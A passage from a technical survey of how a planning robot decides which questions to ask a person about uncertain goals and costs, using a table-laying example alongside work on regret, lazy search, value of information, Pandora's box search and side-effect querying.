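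The correct comparison leaves out the shared steps. If p and q are two plans, the most that p can cost above q is

U(steps only in p) − L(steps only in q).

If the largest possible value of plan p's cost minus plan q's cost is zero or less, p is at least as good as q whatever the true costs are. The largest such difference over all rivals is p's worst regret. To find it, a program can set every step in p to its upper bound and every other step to its lower bound, search for the cheapest plan under those costs, and subtract that plan's cost from p's. Finding the plan with the lowest worst regret takes longer because these settings differ for each plan. *Greediness is not always a vice* (2024) mentions the same criterion for spanning trees, which are networks that connect every point of a graph without loops.

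Plans B and F both include laying a clear table and differ only in where they put the papers. B moves them to a chair, which costs 1 to 3, and F moves them to the cupboard, which costs 4 to 5. B therefore always costs at least 1 less than F. The test on the totals passed only because B's upper bound and F's lower bound were both 9. If laying a clear table cost between 5 and 8, the totals would be [6, 11] for B and [9, 13] for F, and the test would fail even though B would still cost at least 1 less.

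Steps cancel only when their costs are the same in both plans. Laying the table around the papers and laying a clear table have separate bounds, so A and B have no steps to cancel. If the robot knew that the papers made no difference to the work, A and B would differ only by the cost of using the chair. A would then be the better plan, and the robot wouldn't need to ask about costs. Separate bounds can't represent that two unknown costs are equal, or that they tend to rise together.

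### Paying to find out a cost

*Computing shortest paths with uncertainty* (Feder, Motwani and colleagues, 2007) considers a directed graph without cycles in which each edge's length lies in a known interval. The program can pay a fee, which may differ from edge to edge, to learn an exact length. The task is to find the set of edges with the lowest total fee whose exact lengths would be enough to determine the length of the shortest path to within a chosen tolerance. Feder, Motwani and colleagues showed that some versions of this problem are easy to solve or approximate and that others are hard even to approximate.

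The robot can choose the best path without knowing its exact length. In the run where it proved B optimal, the cost of B could still be anywhere from 6 to 9. Finding that cost to within 1 would take at least one cost question, and the answer wouldn't change what the robot did. Later work often requires finding only the best choice. In *Orienting (hyper)graphs under explorable stochastic uncertainty* (2021), for example, a program has to find the cheapest item in each of several sets but doesn't have to learn its cost. It can also use each answer to choose the next question.

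The number of questions needed depends on the problem. *Learning-Augmented Query Policies for Minimum Spanning Tree with Uncertainty* (2022) points out that some graphs cannot be solved without looking up every edge. Researchers therefore compare the number of queries an algorithm makes with the smallest number that would have been enough for the same graph. *Optimal Verification of a Minimum-Weight Basis in an Uncertainty Matroid* (2025) studies how to find the lowest-cost set of queries that would have been enough, for a family of problems that includes spanning trees. The calculation uses the true costs, so it is useful for judging a strategy afterwards but not for choosing the questions. In the dining table example, if laying the table around the papers really costs 6, one question about that step would have been enough to prove A optimal.

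Guarantees of this kind can be too weak to reassure the person answering the questions. *Greediness is not always a vice* cites an algorithm that finds the cheapest of several sets of items using at most d·OPT + d questions, where OPT is the smallest number that would have been enough and d is the size of the largest set. If the sets are plans of up to 10 steps and two well-chosen questions would have been enough, the guarantee still allows the algorithm to ask 30.

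Extra assumptions can reduce the number of queries. *First Passage Percolation with Queried Hints* (2024) models traffic as random, possibly correlated, travel times. Under certain assumptions about road networks, a program can find a nearly shortest route with few queries. The paper also shows that these assumptions are necessary in theory, although its experiments went better than the theory predicted. In *Adaptive Probing Policies for Shortest Path Routing*, Bhaskara, Gollapudi and colleagues start from machine-learning predictions and probe candidate paths to find their true lengths. Asking about a complete plan may suit people better than asking about one step, since most people can more easily say whether a whole drive was worth it than judge the cost of one junction.

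### Several estimates of the same cost

A program may have several ways of estimating a cost, some quick and rough, others slow and accurate. For a road, it can get rough bounds on the travel time from the distance and speed limit, and tighter ones by querying an online service. *A Generalization of the Shortest Path Problem to Graphs* (Weiss, Felner and Kaminka, 2022) gives each edge an ordered list of such estimators. Each returns a lower and an upper bound, and later estimators take longer but never give wider bounds. A person could be the last and slowest estimator on the list.

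Even the last estimator may leave the cost uncertain, so Weiss and colleagues look for the path whose lower bound is lowest once every estimator has been used. They call this bound L\*. No path can cost less than L\*, but the path that achieves it may not be the cheapest. In their worked example, that path has a lower bound of 7 and a true cost of 10, while another path has a lower bound of 8 and a true cost of 9.

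L\* can also be used to show that a path is good enough, because a path π costs at most U(π)/L\* times the optimum. A ratio of 1 would prove π optimal. This is stricter than the stopping test in the combined procedure, which compares π only with its rivals, because L\* is the minimum over all paths, including π. Once the householder has refused A and accepted B, L\* is 6, which is B's own lower bound. B's upper bound is 9, so the ratio is 1.5, although B is certainly the best acceptable plan. *Tightest Admissible Shortest Path* (2023) studies how to find the path with the smallest ratio that the available estimates can prove.

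Weiss and colleagues modified uniform-cost search to find L\* using lower bounds. Their algorithm, BEAUTY, applies each edge's estimators in order, starting with the fastest. It stops estimating an edge once the path through it can no longer have a lower bound below the best one already recorded for the state the edge leads to. A second algorithm, A-BEAUTY, runs the search several times. The first run uses mostly the fastest estimators, and A-BEAUTY uses the result to choose which paths to estimate more carefully in the next run.

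Both were tested on 914 problems from 12 planning domains, with three artificial estimators for each action. The baseline applied the most accurate estimator to every edge it reached.

| Algorithm | Slowest estimates used, compared with baseline | States expanded, compared with baseline |
|---|---|---|
| BEAUTY | 61% | 100% |
| A-BEAUTY, up to 2 runs | 46% | 183% |
| A-BEAUTY, up to 10 runs | 45% | 850% |

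BEAUTY avoided about 40% of the slowest estimates without any extra search. Two runs of A-BEAUTY raised this to 54%, but running it up to ten times added almost nothing on average. The savings varied widely between domains. Two runs needed 10% of the slowest estimates in the elevator domain and 59% in the cave-diving domain. If the slowest estimator is a person, doubling the search to avoid a few more questions is probably worthwhile, since a computer can expand many states in the time a person takes to answer one question.

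### Lazy search

Robot motion planning has a similar problem. The program searches a graph of possible arm positions, and checking whether the arm can move from one position to the next without hitting anything takes much longer than the search itself. A* checks every edge leaving each state it expands, including many that are never part of a promising path.

Lazy search puts off the checks. Dellin and Srinivasa (2016), in *A Unifying Formalism for Shortest Path Problems with Expensive Edge Evaluations*, describe a general version called LazySP:

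1. Give every edge a quick estimate that never exceeds its true cost, such as its straight-line length.
2. Find the shortest path using these estimates and any true costs found so far.
3. If the program has checked every edge on that path, return it.
4. Otherwise choose one or more unchecked edges, at least one of them on the path, find their true costs and go back to step 2.

The returned path is optimal because its length is exact and no other path can be shorter. Every other path's estimated length is at least the length of the returned path, and its true length is at least its estimate. The choice of edges in step 4 affects the number of checks but not the proof. Dellin and Srinivasa compared seven selection rules on three kinds of problem. The table gives the average number of edges checked for four of the rules.

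| Problem | Every edge from the next state, as in A* | First unchecked edge on the path | First and last in turn | Most likely to be on a short path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random graphs | 87 | 36 | 22 | 20 |
| Square maps with obstacles | 69 | 27 | 18 | 14 |
| Robot arm clearing a table | 949 | 64 | 55 | 48 |

Checking only the first unchecked edge on the path cut the robot arm's average planning time from 270 seconds to about 6. The last rule in the table considers all possible paths, giving shorter ones more weight, and picks the edge most likely to be on a path. It needed the fewest checks in all three kinds of problem but was only slightly faster on the arm, because choosing the edges also took time. Alternating between the two ends of the path did nearly as well. Which end was better to start from depended on the task. When the arm had to leave a cramped starting position, working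 forwards needed 50 checks and working backwards needed 96. When it had to return to that position, working forwards needed 79 and working backwards needed 31.

The combined procedure is also lazy, since it asks a goal question only when a promising path reaches an unknown state. But LazySP has no upper bounds, so it must check every edge on the path it returns. For the dining table, LazySP would ask about both steps of plan B before accepting the plan. The combined procedure can skip those two questions because, given its upper bounds, B cannot cost more than F.

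When a person replaces the collision checker, the time spent choosing questions matters much less, up to a point. One of Dellin and Srinivasa's rules took nearly an hour to choose edges on the arm problem, and few people would wait that long for the next question. A person may also be unable to give an exact cost. A search that works with bounds can still use answers such as "between one and three" or "less than moving them to the cupboard", but LazySP as written needs a single number.

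One answer can also affect many edges. A collision check covers one movement of the arm, but a householder who says that papers should never go on chairs has raised the cost of using every chair in the house. The robot should update all of these costs before it searches again. LazySP moves from one candidate path to another whenever a check raises the cost of the first. This is fine when a program does the checking, but a person would be asked about the chair, then the study, then the chair again, with no obvious reason for the changes. It may be better to finish asking about one plan first, even if that takes a question or two more. A person, unlike a collision checker, may also give a different answer the second time.

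### Constraint problems with missing preferences

Constraint solving more closely matches the case of asking a person. In a constraint problem, the solver must choose a value for each of several variables, such as a time and a room for every meeting. Constraints specify which combinations of values are allowed, and soft constraints also specify how good each combination is. In *Elicitation Strategies for Soft Constraint Problems with Missing Preferences*, Gelain, Pini and colleagues considered problems where the user has stated only some of these preferences, because stating them all would be tedious or some are private.

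A solution is possibly optimal if it is best for at least one way of filling in the missing preferences, and necessarily optimal if it is best for all of them. The plan returned by the combined procedure is necessarily optimal in the same sense. To test for a necessarily optimal solution, the solver finds the best solution twice, first with every missing preference set to its worst possible value and then with each set to its best. If the two solutions have equal scores above the minimum, every solution that is best with the worst values is necessarily optimal.

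One example in the literature is a couple planning a honeymoon. Preferences run from 0 to 1, and a trip's score is that of its worst feature. Flying to the Maldives and staying in a bungalow scores 0.2, and all the preferences behind that score are known. Staying in a suite there could score up to 0.7, but the couple haven't said how much they like the suite. The best guaranteed score is 0.2 and the best possible score is 0.7, so no trip is necessarily optimal yet and the solver has to ask.

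The solver uses branch and bound, a method that assigns the variables one at a time and remembers the best complete solution so far. At each stage it calculates the best score that the partial solution could still reach, treating missing preferences as favourably as possible. If this is no better than the best complete solution, the solver abandons the branch. Questions can come during the search or after it. Gelain and colleagues varied three settings:

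- when the solver asks: after each value it assigns, each time it completes a solution, or only at the end of a full search;
- what it asks for: all the missing preferences in the candidate solution, or only some, such as the worst;
- who chooses the next value to try: the solver or the user.

The combinations were tested on randomly generated problems, most with 10 variables and 5 values for each. When a solution was scored by its worst feature, the best solver that chose its own values asked for no more than about 10% of the missing preferences. It asked each time it completed a solution, and only for the worst missing preference. A baseline that asked for missing preferences at random had to ask for nearly all of them.

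However, the number of answers understates the user's work. A user who has to name the worst of eight missing preferences gives one answer but must think about all eight. Gelain and colleagues also counted every preference the user had to consider. With the solver that asked for 10%, the user could have to consider up to 60% if they had stated nothing in advance. Letting the user choose the next value from the options that best fitted their earlier choices reduced the answers to under 5%, but it required more thought than a simpler form of help in which the user ignored those choices.

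Problems where the costs add up, as they do along a path, needed many more answers. With no costs given in advance, the best solver that chose its own values asked for just under half of them, and the user had to consider about 70%. This is expected because every cost contributes to a sum, whereas one bad feature can determine the score when only the worst counts. A missing cost could also be anything from zero to infinity, so the solver could not accept a solution until it knew every cost in it. Gelain and colleagues left for future work problems where each missing preference has its own range, as the actions at the dining table do.

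They also tested constraints that a solution either satisfies or violates, which makes each missing preference much like an "unknown" in a relaxed goal test. All the solvers then asked for less than 20% of the missing preferences, even on the hardest problems, those on the border between having a solution and having none. The best solver asked whether any of the missing combinations in a candidate solution was forbidden, so a single "no" confirmed that all of them were allowed. A question like "is anything here not right?" about the dining table would similarly replace several separate goal questions.

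These methods all assume that only values are missing, and that the variables and the constraints connecting them are known from the start. *Learning Modulo Theories for preference elicitation in hybrid domains* (2015) points out this limitation in its review of the approach, and notes that the questions concern individual constraints, from which the solver works out how good a whole solution is.

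Gelain and colleagues contrast their approach with earlier work by Boutilier and colleagues, who asked users for bounds on the parameters of a utility function and used the answers to reduce the worst-case regret. That method can stop with a nearly optimal solution, often after far fewer questions than proving optimality would take. Gelain's solvers ask for exact values and continue until they find a necessarily optimal solution, although a user can interrupt them earlier and take the best solution found so far.

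## Which question to ask, and when asking is worth its cost

A solver that keeps asking until it has proved a plan optimal ignores the time and attention each question takes from someone, and that it might interrupt them. To decide whether a question is worth asking, the robot has to know how much the answer would be worth. Russell's argument about averaging implies that a robot that can still get evidence can do better than the best plan for the average objective. The robot can weigh the size of that improvement against the burden of asking.

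### The value of an answer

Let θ stand for an objective the householder might have, and C(π,θ) for the cost of plan π under that objective. Without further evidence, the robot's lowest expected cost is

min over π of E[C(π,θ)].

If the robot can hear an answer o before it chooses, its expected cost becomes

E over o of ( min over π of E[C(π,θ) | o] ).

Before asking a question, the robot can compare the expected cost of its best plan without asking with the expected cost if it hears the answer and then chooses the best plan. Leaving out the cost of asking, the second amount can't be higher than the first, because the robot could ignore the answer and carry out the same plan. The first amount minus the second is the value of information, and the robot should ask if this exceeds the cost of asking. The robot can still choose by average cost if it averages the cost of whole strategies, which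 say what to do after each answer, rather than the cost of single plans.

In the dining table example, suppose the exact costs are 6 for A (papers on the table), 7 for B (on a chair) and 10 for F (in the cupboard). Suppose also that the householder would accept A with probability 0.4, B with probability 0.8 and F with certainty, and that a rejection adds 20 to the cost. Without asking, the expected cost is 6 + 0.6 × 20 = 18 for A, 7 + 0.2 × 20 = 11 for B and 10 for F, so the robot uses the cupboard.

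| Question | After "yes" | After "no" | Average cost of the plan | Value of information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is A acceptable? | A, 6 | F, 10 | 8.4 | 1.6 |
| Is B acceptable? | B, 7 | F, 10 | 7.6 | 2.4 |

Either question is worth asking if it costs 1. A question has no value if its answer can't change the plan, however uncertain the robot is about the answer. The costs of questions and plans have to be in the same units, so somebody must decide how much robot effort it is worth spending to avoid interrupting a householder's phone call.

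Feldman and Sproull (1977) made this kind of calculation in *Decision Theory and Artificial Intelligence II* for a hungry monkey that has to stand on a box to reach some bananas. A wooden box will hold the monkey and a cardboard one won't, and there is a 0.8 chance that the box is wooden. Without a test, the best plan has an expected utility of 87. Walking to the box and thumping it costs 10 and shows for certain what the box is made of, which raises the expected utility to 88. Inspecting the box from across the room costs 20 and gives the right answer 90% of the time, which lowers the expected utility to 69. Thumping is therefore slightly better than not testing, although Feldman and Sproull point out that a planner might treat so small a difference as a tie, since the probabilities and utilities are uncertain.

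### Weitzman's rule for the order of questions

With several candidate plans, the robot also has to decide what order to ask its questions in and when to stop. Weitzman (1979) solved this problem for independent answers in *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative*. In his version, a searcher called Pandora faces closed boxes, each with an unknown reward and a fee for opening it, and may keep only one reward. Here a box is a candidate plan, and opening it means asking whether the plan is acceptable.

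Suppose a candidate plan costs x, the householder would accept it with probability p, and a question costs c. Suppose also that the robot already has an acceptable plan that costs z. Asking about the candidate saves z − x with probability p, so it breaks even when p(z − x) = c, which gives

z = x + c/p.

Weitzman calls this the reservation price. It depends only on the candidate itself. His rule has two parts, given here for costs rather than rewards:

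- Ask next about the candidate with the lowest reservation price.
- Stop when the best confirmed plan costs less than the reservation price of every candidate the robot hasn't asked about.

With a question cost of 1, the reservation price is 6 + 1/0.4 = 8.5 for A and 7 + 1/0.8 = 8.25 for B. Both are below 10, so the robot should ask, starting with B. If the householder accepts B, the robot stops, because 7 is less than A's reservation price of 8.5. Otherwise it asks about A, and if the householder refuses A too, it uses the cupboard.

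| Strategy | Average number of questions | Average cost of the plan | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use F without asking | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Ask about A only | 1 | 8.4 | 9.4 |
| Ask about B only | 1 | 7.6 | 8.6 |
| Ask about A, then B if refused | 1.6 | 6.96 | 8.56 |
| Ask about B, then A if refused | 1.2 | 7.28 | 8.48 |

A search that asks about states in order of cost would start with A. It finds lower-cost plans on average, but it asks more questions, and at this question cost the extra questions add more than they save. Below a question cost of 0.8, A has the lower reservation price and the robot should ask about it first. Between 1.6 and 2.4, only B is worth asking about, and above 2.4 the robot should go straight to the cupboard. Most of the benefit comes from asking at all. Starting with A instead of B changes the expected total cost by only 0.08, and a small error in the probabilities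 could reverse which is better.

The order can matter more when the rewards vary widely. In Weitzman's example, a company can develop either or both of two technologies for the same purpose. Developing alpha costs 15 and saves either 100 or 55, with equal probability. Developing omega costs 20 and has a 0.2 chance of saving 240, but otherwise saves nothing. Alpha is cheaper to develop, saves more on average and carries less risk, yet the company should develop omega first. Without discounting for time, starting with omega saves an average of 78 after development costs, while starting with alpha saves 75. If omega succeeds, the company doesn't have to pay for alpha, but omega would still be worth trying after either result from alpha. Similarly, a question that will probably get a "no" can be worth asking first if a "yes" would save a lot and end the questioning.

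*Recent Developments in Pandora's Box Problem* (Beyhaghi and Cai, 2023) describes how Kleinberg and colleagues proved the rule by comparing the search with one where looking is free. The proof takes four steps when the questions are yes-or-no and the robot never uses A or B without approval.

1. Each question costs c, and the householder says "yes" with probability p, whatever the earlier answers were. On average, the robot would therefore pay the same if questions were free and each "yes" cost c/p.
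2. With this change, carrying out an approved plan costs at least x + c/p, its reservation price. It costs more if the robot has also paid for a "yes" that it doesn't use.
3. No strategy can therefore do better, on average, than always getting the acceptable plan with the lowest reservation price, where F counts as 10.
4. Weitzman's rule achieves this, because it asks in order of reservation price and uses the first plan the householder approves.

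For the dining table, the limit in the third step is 0.8 × 8.25 + 0.2 × (0.4 × 8.5 + 0.6 × 10) = 8.48, the same as the total for asking about B first.

Feldman and Sproull ordered a search in much the same way two years before Weitzman's paper. In their example, a monkey looks for a box one floor square at a time. To score a square, it divides the cost of looking there by the probability of finding a box, then subtracts the result from the usefulness of a box in that square. It ranks the squares by this score.

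The rule also extends to some more complicated questioning. Beyhaghi and Cai report that a generalized version is optimal when the searcher inspects each option in stages and can abandon it after any stage. A robot could use this version to ask a quick question about a plan before a more detailed one. Another version works when each question can be asked only after one particular earlier question. For example, "which shelf?" makes sense only after "may they go in the cupboard?"

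### Acting without asking

Weitzman's searcher must open a box before taking what is in it, but a robot can lay the table without asking first. This made no difference above because a rejected table cost 20. Suppose it costs only 5, perhaps because the householder would just move the papers. Plan B without any questions then costs 7 + 0.2 × 5 = 8 on average, less than the 8.48 under Weitzman's rule. In this example, the robot should act without asking whenever a rejected table costs less than 7.4.

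Doval (2017), in *Whether or not to open Pandora's box*, studied the general problem, in which the searcher may take any box unopened. Both the best order and the best time to stop can differ from Weitzman's. According to Beyhaghi and Cai, later researchers proved that finding the best strategy is NP-hard, so no efficient method is likely to solve every case. A simpler approach is to decide in advance which boxes to take unopened and which to take only after opening, then follow a fixed order. The best strategy of this kind always achieves at least 80% of the highest possible reward minus fees. For the robot, this would mean deciding before it starts which arrangements are safe enough to use without permission.

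### When one answer changes the others

The probabilities 0.4 and 0.8 don't say whether the answers about A and B are related. In the three candidate rules from earlier they are, since anyone who would accept papers on the table would also accept them on a chair. Suppose the robot now gives these rules the following weights:

| Candidate goal | Probability | Cheapest acceptable plan |
|---|---|---|
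| Papers may stay on the table | 0.4 | A, 6 |
| Papers must leave the table | 0.4 | B, 7 |
| Papers must be in the cupboard | 0.2 | F, 10 |

A still has a 0.4 chance of being acceptable, and B still has a 0.8 chance. The reservation prices therefore stay the same, but the expected totals change.

| Strategy | Total if the answers are independent | Total if they are linked |
|---|---|---|
| Ask about B only | 8.6 | 8.6 |
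| Ask about B, then A if refused | 8.48 | 8.8 |
| Ask about A, then B if refused | 8.56 | 8.8 |
| Ask where the papers may go, at a cost of 1 | 7.96 | 8.2 |
| Ask where the papers may go, at a cost of 1.5 | 8.46 | 8.7 |

If the householder refuses B, the robot following Weitzman's rule asks about A next, because 8.5 is less than 10. But a householder who won't have the papers on a chair won't have them on the table either, so that question is wasted. The robot should ask only about B, for a total of 8.6. The proof fails at its first step, which holds only if earlier answers don't change the chance of a "yes". Here a "no" to B lowers the chance for A from 0.4 to zero, and a "yes" to B raises it to 0.5.

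The answer to the open question, which asks where the papers may go, tells the robot the whole rule. The robot then carries out the acceptable plan with the lowest cost, which averages 7.2. The answer is worth 2.8, compared with 2.4 for the question about B, so the open question is better only if it costs less than 0.4 more. It probably costs more to ask, because the householder has to think of the possibilities instead of judging one. At a cost of 1, the open question is the best choice in the table, but at 1.5 it is slightly worse than asking about B.

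Recalculating the reservation prices after every answer would let the robot avoid the wasted question about A, but it wouldn't give the best strategy in general. A reservation price counts only what the robot would save by using the plan it asks about. A robot following these prices would never ask about the attic, at a cost of 15, even if the answer would show whether the householder still needs the papers tonight, and therefore whether the papers can go on a chair.

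Weitzman notes that his model leaves out learning about correlated options, and warns that the rule "does not readily generalize". Beyhaghi and Cai's survey shows that if the searcher knows the links between boxes only from past examples, getting even reasonably close to the best adaptive strategy can take an exponential number of examples. An easier target is the best strategy that opens boxes in a fixed order but can stop at any time. When the aim is to minimize total cost, a generalized form of Weitzman's rule stays within a constant factor of that strategy's cost.

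### Splitting the possibilities evenly

A common approach to linked answers, called generalized binary search, is to ask the question that divides the remaining possibilities most evenly, as in twenty questions. If each yes-or-no answer can remove about half the probability, about ten questions are enough to identify one of 1,000 equally likely rules. *Acting under Uncertainty for Information Gathering and Shared Autonomy* (Javdani, 2017), a doctoral thesis on robotics, reviews the method's guarantee that, if every answer is correct and the least likely possibility has probability p_min, the expected cost of the questions is at most ln(1/p_min) + 1 times the lowest possible.

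This guarantee applies to finding the exact rule, which the robot often doesn't need. At the dining table, a question about A divides the probability 0.4 to 0.6, while one about B divides it 0.8 to 0.2. A robot that chooses the most even split therefore asks about A first, then about B if the householder refuses, for a total of 8.8. It uses questions to distinguish "may stay" from "must leave", although plan B is acceptable under both and costs at most 1 more than the best plan.

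The robot could instead calculate the value of information for each question and ask the one with the highest value after subtracting its cost. This method correctly chooses B here, but it can stop too soon because some answers are useful only in combination. Suppose the papers could go in the study for a total cost of 7, but only if no guest is sleeping there and the desk is free. Each condition holds independently with probability 0.7, and a rejected arrangement again costs 20 more. If the robot learns only that there is no guest, the study costs 7 + 0.3 × 20 = 13 on average, so the robot still uses the cupboard. The same is true if it learns only that the desk is free. Each question therefore has a value of zero on its own. Together they have a value of 0.49 × 3 = 1.47, since the study saves 3 when both conditions hold. If each question costs 0.5 and the robot asks the second only after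 a "yes" to the first, the average cost of asking is 0.85 and the net gain is 0.62.

Looking further ahead fixes this in principle, but choosing the best set of questions by their value of information is in general even harder than an NP-hard problem.

### Reducing only the uncertainty that affects the decision

Javdani's approach avoids both problems by changing what the questions are meant to achieve. Each possible decision has a decision region, the set of hypotheses under which that decision would be good enough. The robot can stop asking as soon as all remaining hypotheses lie inside one region, even if it doesn't know which of them is true.

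Suppose a plan is good enough if it is acceptable and costs at most 1 more than the best acceptable plan. The region for A then contains only "may stay", the region for B contains "may stay" and "must leave", and the region for F contains only "must be in the cupboard". One question about B is enough to choose a plan, whatever the answer.

To choose a question, the program looks for hypotheses that still call for different decisions. The simplest version links two hypotheses if no single decision suits both, and weights the link by the product of their probabilities. At the dining table, "may stay" and "must leave" have no link because B suits both. Each is linked to "must be in the cupboard", with a weight of 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08. An answer removes a link when it rules out either hypothesis. A question about B always removes both links, for a total weight of 0.16. A question about A removes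 both after a "yes" but only one after a "no", for an average of 0.112, so the program asks about B.

Linking hypotheses in pairs is not always enough, because each pair among three hypotheses might share a suitable decision even if no single decision suits all three. Javdani's first method, HyperEdge Cutting (HEC), therefore links groups of k hypotheses, where k depends on how much the regions overlap. At each step it asks the question expected to remove the most weight relative to its cost.

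Choosing one question at a time works well here because the weight is adaptively submodular, a form of diminishing returns in which the expected benefit of a question, measured in weight removed, never grows as the robot collects other answers. A general result by Golovin and Krause therefore guarantees that the expected cost of HEC's questions is at most (k ln(1/p_min) + 1) times the lowest possible. The value of information doesn't have this property. In the example of the study, the question about the desk is worth nothing at first and 2.1 once the robot knows there is no guest.

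That limit is loose. With 1,682 equally likely hypotheses and k = 3, it allows about 23 times the lowest possible cost. In practice, HEC did much better than its competitors. Javdani tested it on film recommendation with 1,682 films, where the program asks which of two films the user prefers and has to find a group of similar films that contains the one the user wants. Javdani simulated the answers from existing ratings. The table gives the average number of questions each method asked when it could stop as soon as one group was certain to contain the right film.

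| Method | 8 groups, each film in 2 | 12 groups, each film in 4 |
|---|---|---|
| HEC | 6.7 | 5.3 |
| Links between pairs, with each film assigned to one group at random | 8.0 | 6.4 |
| Even splitting | 8.5 | 7.4 |
| Value of information, one question ahead | 10.3 | 8.8 |

Looking one question ahead did worst at recommending films, probably because a single comparison between films seldom settles which group to recommend. But it did about as well as HEC when a simulated robot had to find a button by touch and press it. Two or three touches were usually enough, so planning further ahead could add little. For a short household task with one or two useful questions, looking one question ahead may be all the robot needs.

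HEC becomes slow when the regions overlap a lot. With each film in five groups, it failed to choose a question within an hour. Javdani's second method, DiRECt, gives each decision its own problem, which is to tell the hypotheses that decision suits from all the others. It then combines the results so that solving any one problem is enough. Its guarantee is weaker, with a factor that can grow with the number of decisions, but it asked about as many questions as HEC and ran much faster. Both methods also beat the one-step calculation on a real conservation problem, where experts had proposed eight explanations for the poor breeding of whooping cranes and seven ways to respond.

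However, someone has to decide in advance what counts as good enough, and that choice determines how much the robot asks. At the dining table, if only the best plan will do, the robot asks about A and then B if necessary, for a total cost of 8.8. With a tolerance of 1, the total is 8.6. With a tolerance of 4, the cupboard is good enough under every rule, so the robot asks nothing and the total is 10. Javdani's methods try to reach a chosen standard at the lowest cost of asking, but they don't weigh a better plan against the cost of another question, so a designer would have to consider that cost when setting the tolerance. The methods also assume that the true hypothesis is on the list.

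### Questions to a teammate who is already at work

When the person is already working on the task, the robot can learn by watching as well as by asking, and a question is worth less if the person's next few steps would answer it anyway. Macke, Mirsky and Stone studied this in *Expected Value of Communication for Planning in Ad Hoc Teamworks* (2021). In ad hoc teamwork, a robot has to cooperate with someone it has never worked with before. Their example is a hospital robot that fetches tools for a physician, who would rather not be interrupted but will answer an occasional question.

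In the test problem, a worker walks to one of several workstations and a robot has to bring the right tool there. The robot doesn't know which station the worker has chosen. It can rule out a station when the worker takes a step that is not on a shortest route to it, or it can ask, "Is your goal one of these stations?" and list any number of stations. The worker stops to answer, so a question delays both of them.

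For any two possible goals, asking can help only while two conditions hold:

- the worker's movements have not yet shown which of the goals is the true one;
- the robot's best next action depends on which it is.

In one of their examples, the teammate might take up to five steps before its route reveals its goal. From one starting square, the robot has to choose between routes from step 4 onwards, so a question could be useful at step 4 or 5. From another starting square, its choice doesn't matter until step 7. By then it will have seen where the teammate is going, so it never needs to ask.

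These limits are for the worst case, and the teammate may be very unlikely to take the most ambiguous route. Macke and colleagues therefore calculate the expected number of steps before the teammate does something that fits only one of the two goals. They use this to estimate how long the robot would remain unsure what to do, with and without the answer to a question. The difference is the question's value, and the robot asks only if that value is higher than the cost of asking. With 50 stations there are 2^50 possible lists to ask about, so the robot searches for a good one with a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly combines and varies the best lists found so far.

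Each question in these experiments cost 0.5 of a step plus a charge for every station it listed. If all 50 stations are equally likely, a question that splits them evenly lists 25 and costs 3 steps when the charge is 0.1 of a step per station, or 13 when it is 0.5. A question that lists fewer stations can therefore be the better choice, even though it is less informative.

Macke and colleagues ran 100 simulated problems on a 20 × 20 grid with 50 stations and 5 toolboxes. They compared their method with a robot that never asked and waited whenever it was unsure, a robot that asked random questions when asking could help, and two improved versions of the robot that asked. One improved version took account of costs and probabilities, and the other tried to find out which toolbox to visit before asking about the station. Their method did about as well as the improved versions when listing stations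 was free, and much better than all the others as the charge for listing them rose. It asked 23% fewer questions in total at a charge of 0.5 than when listing was free. It did better than the robot that never asked even when asking was hardly ever worthwhile.

The method needed several hours of calculation for each problem before the robot started. Each run then took about 9 seconds of calculation, compared with less than a quarter of a second for the simpler methods. Nine seconds spread over a whole task is probably acceptable when a person is answering, but in a house where the furniture moves every day, the long calculation might have to be repeated each time. The worker in the experiments was a program that always took a shortest route and answered truthfully, so the results don't show how well the method works with people who wander or give wrong answers.

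The same reasoning about timing applies at the dining table. With the costs used here, all three plans include laying the dishes and cutlery, at a total cost of 6, so the robot can do that first and ask about the papers only when it has nothing else to do. If the householder is likely to take the papers away in the meantime, waiting may make the question unnecessary.

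## What the goal description leaves out

Asking at the right time doesn't help if the robot's model can't represent what it should ask about. The guarantees in the earlier sections hold only if the true goal set lies between the confirmed goals G− and the possible goals G+, and the true costs lie within their bounds, but the search procedure doesn't check either condition.

Suppose the papers on the dining table are receipts that the householder has spent the afternoon sorting by date. The robot's states record where the papers are but not their order, so "papers in the cupboard" describes both a sorted stack and a jumbled heap. That state has been in G− from the start. The robot sweeps up the receipts in one armful, shuts them in the cupboard and lays the table, and the goal test returns "yes". It doesn't ask first because it calculates that no answer could improve the plan. Asking might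 not have helped, because if the robot had asked whether the papers could go on a chair, the householder might have pictured a neat stack and agreed.

Costs can be wrong in the same way. Under the earlier bounds, plan B (papers on a chair) costs at most 9 and plan F (papers in the cupboard) costs at least 9. Once the householder accepts B, the robot therefore chooses it, with a calculated regret of zero. But if moving the papers to the chair jumbles them and really costs 20, B costs at least 25. F costs at most 11 if the receipts stay in order on the way to the cupboard, so the actual regret is at least 14.

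If an acceptable state is missing from G+, the robot overlooks a lower-cost plan or reports that it can't do the task. If an unacceptable state is in G−, the robot may do something the householder objects to. A designer who is unsure about a state should therefore include it in G+ and leave it out of G−, even though the robot will then ask more questions.

The robot can discover that its list of candidate goals is wrong only if the answers rule out every candidate. A householder who refused even the cupboard would rule them all out, but the robot has no reason to ask about a goal it has already confirmed. More evidence may not help. Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *The Principal–Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence*, analysed a robot that learns preferences from a person's orders. If its model omits something the person cares about, there is always some chance that it will act suboptimally,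 however long it learns.

### Damage along the way

The receipts are still jumbled when the robot finishes, so a more detailed goal test could detect the problem. Other harm leaves no trace in the final state. For example, the robot might drag a chair across the floor and wake a child who is asleep again by dinner. G(s) depends only on the state at the end of the plan, so this plan would satisfy even a perfect description of the finished table.

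A designer can account for the damage a plan causes by adding it to the cost of the action, keeping a record of past events in the state, or forbidding the plan from passing through certain states. But somebody has to think of the damage first, and some damage only results from many plans combined. A route planner that sends every driver down the same side street can cause a traffic jam, even though each route looked good on its own.

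### Asking what the robot may change

Zhang, Durfee and Singh (2018), in *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality*, divide the features of the world into three groups: free, locked and unknown. The robot may change free features, such as its own position, but not locked ones. It doesn't know whether the user would mind a change to an unknown feature, so it treats the feature as locked until the user gives permission. The planner excludes every state in which a locked or unknown feature differs from its starting value, so it also rules out temporary changes.

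In their example, a robot has to turn off a switch. The quickest route dirties a carpet, and others involve moving boxes or opening doors. To find out which features are worth asking about, the program works as follows:

1. Find the best plan with every unknown feature free, and list the unknown features it changes.
2. Lock some combination of the listed features, find the best plan again, and add any new features it changes to the list.
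3. Repeat step 2 until the list stops growing and the program has covered every combination.

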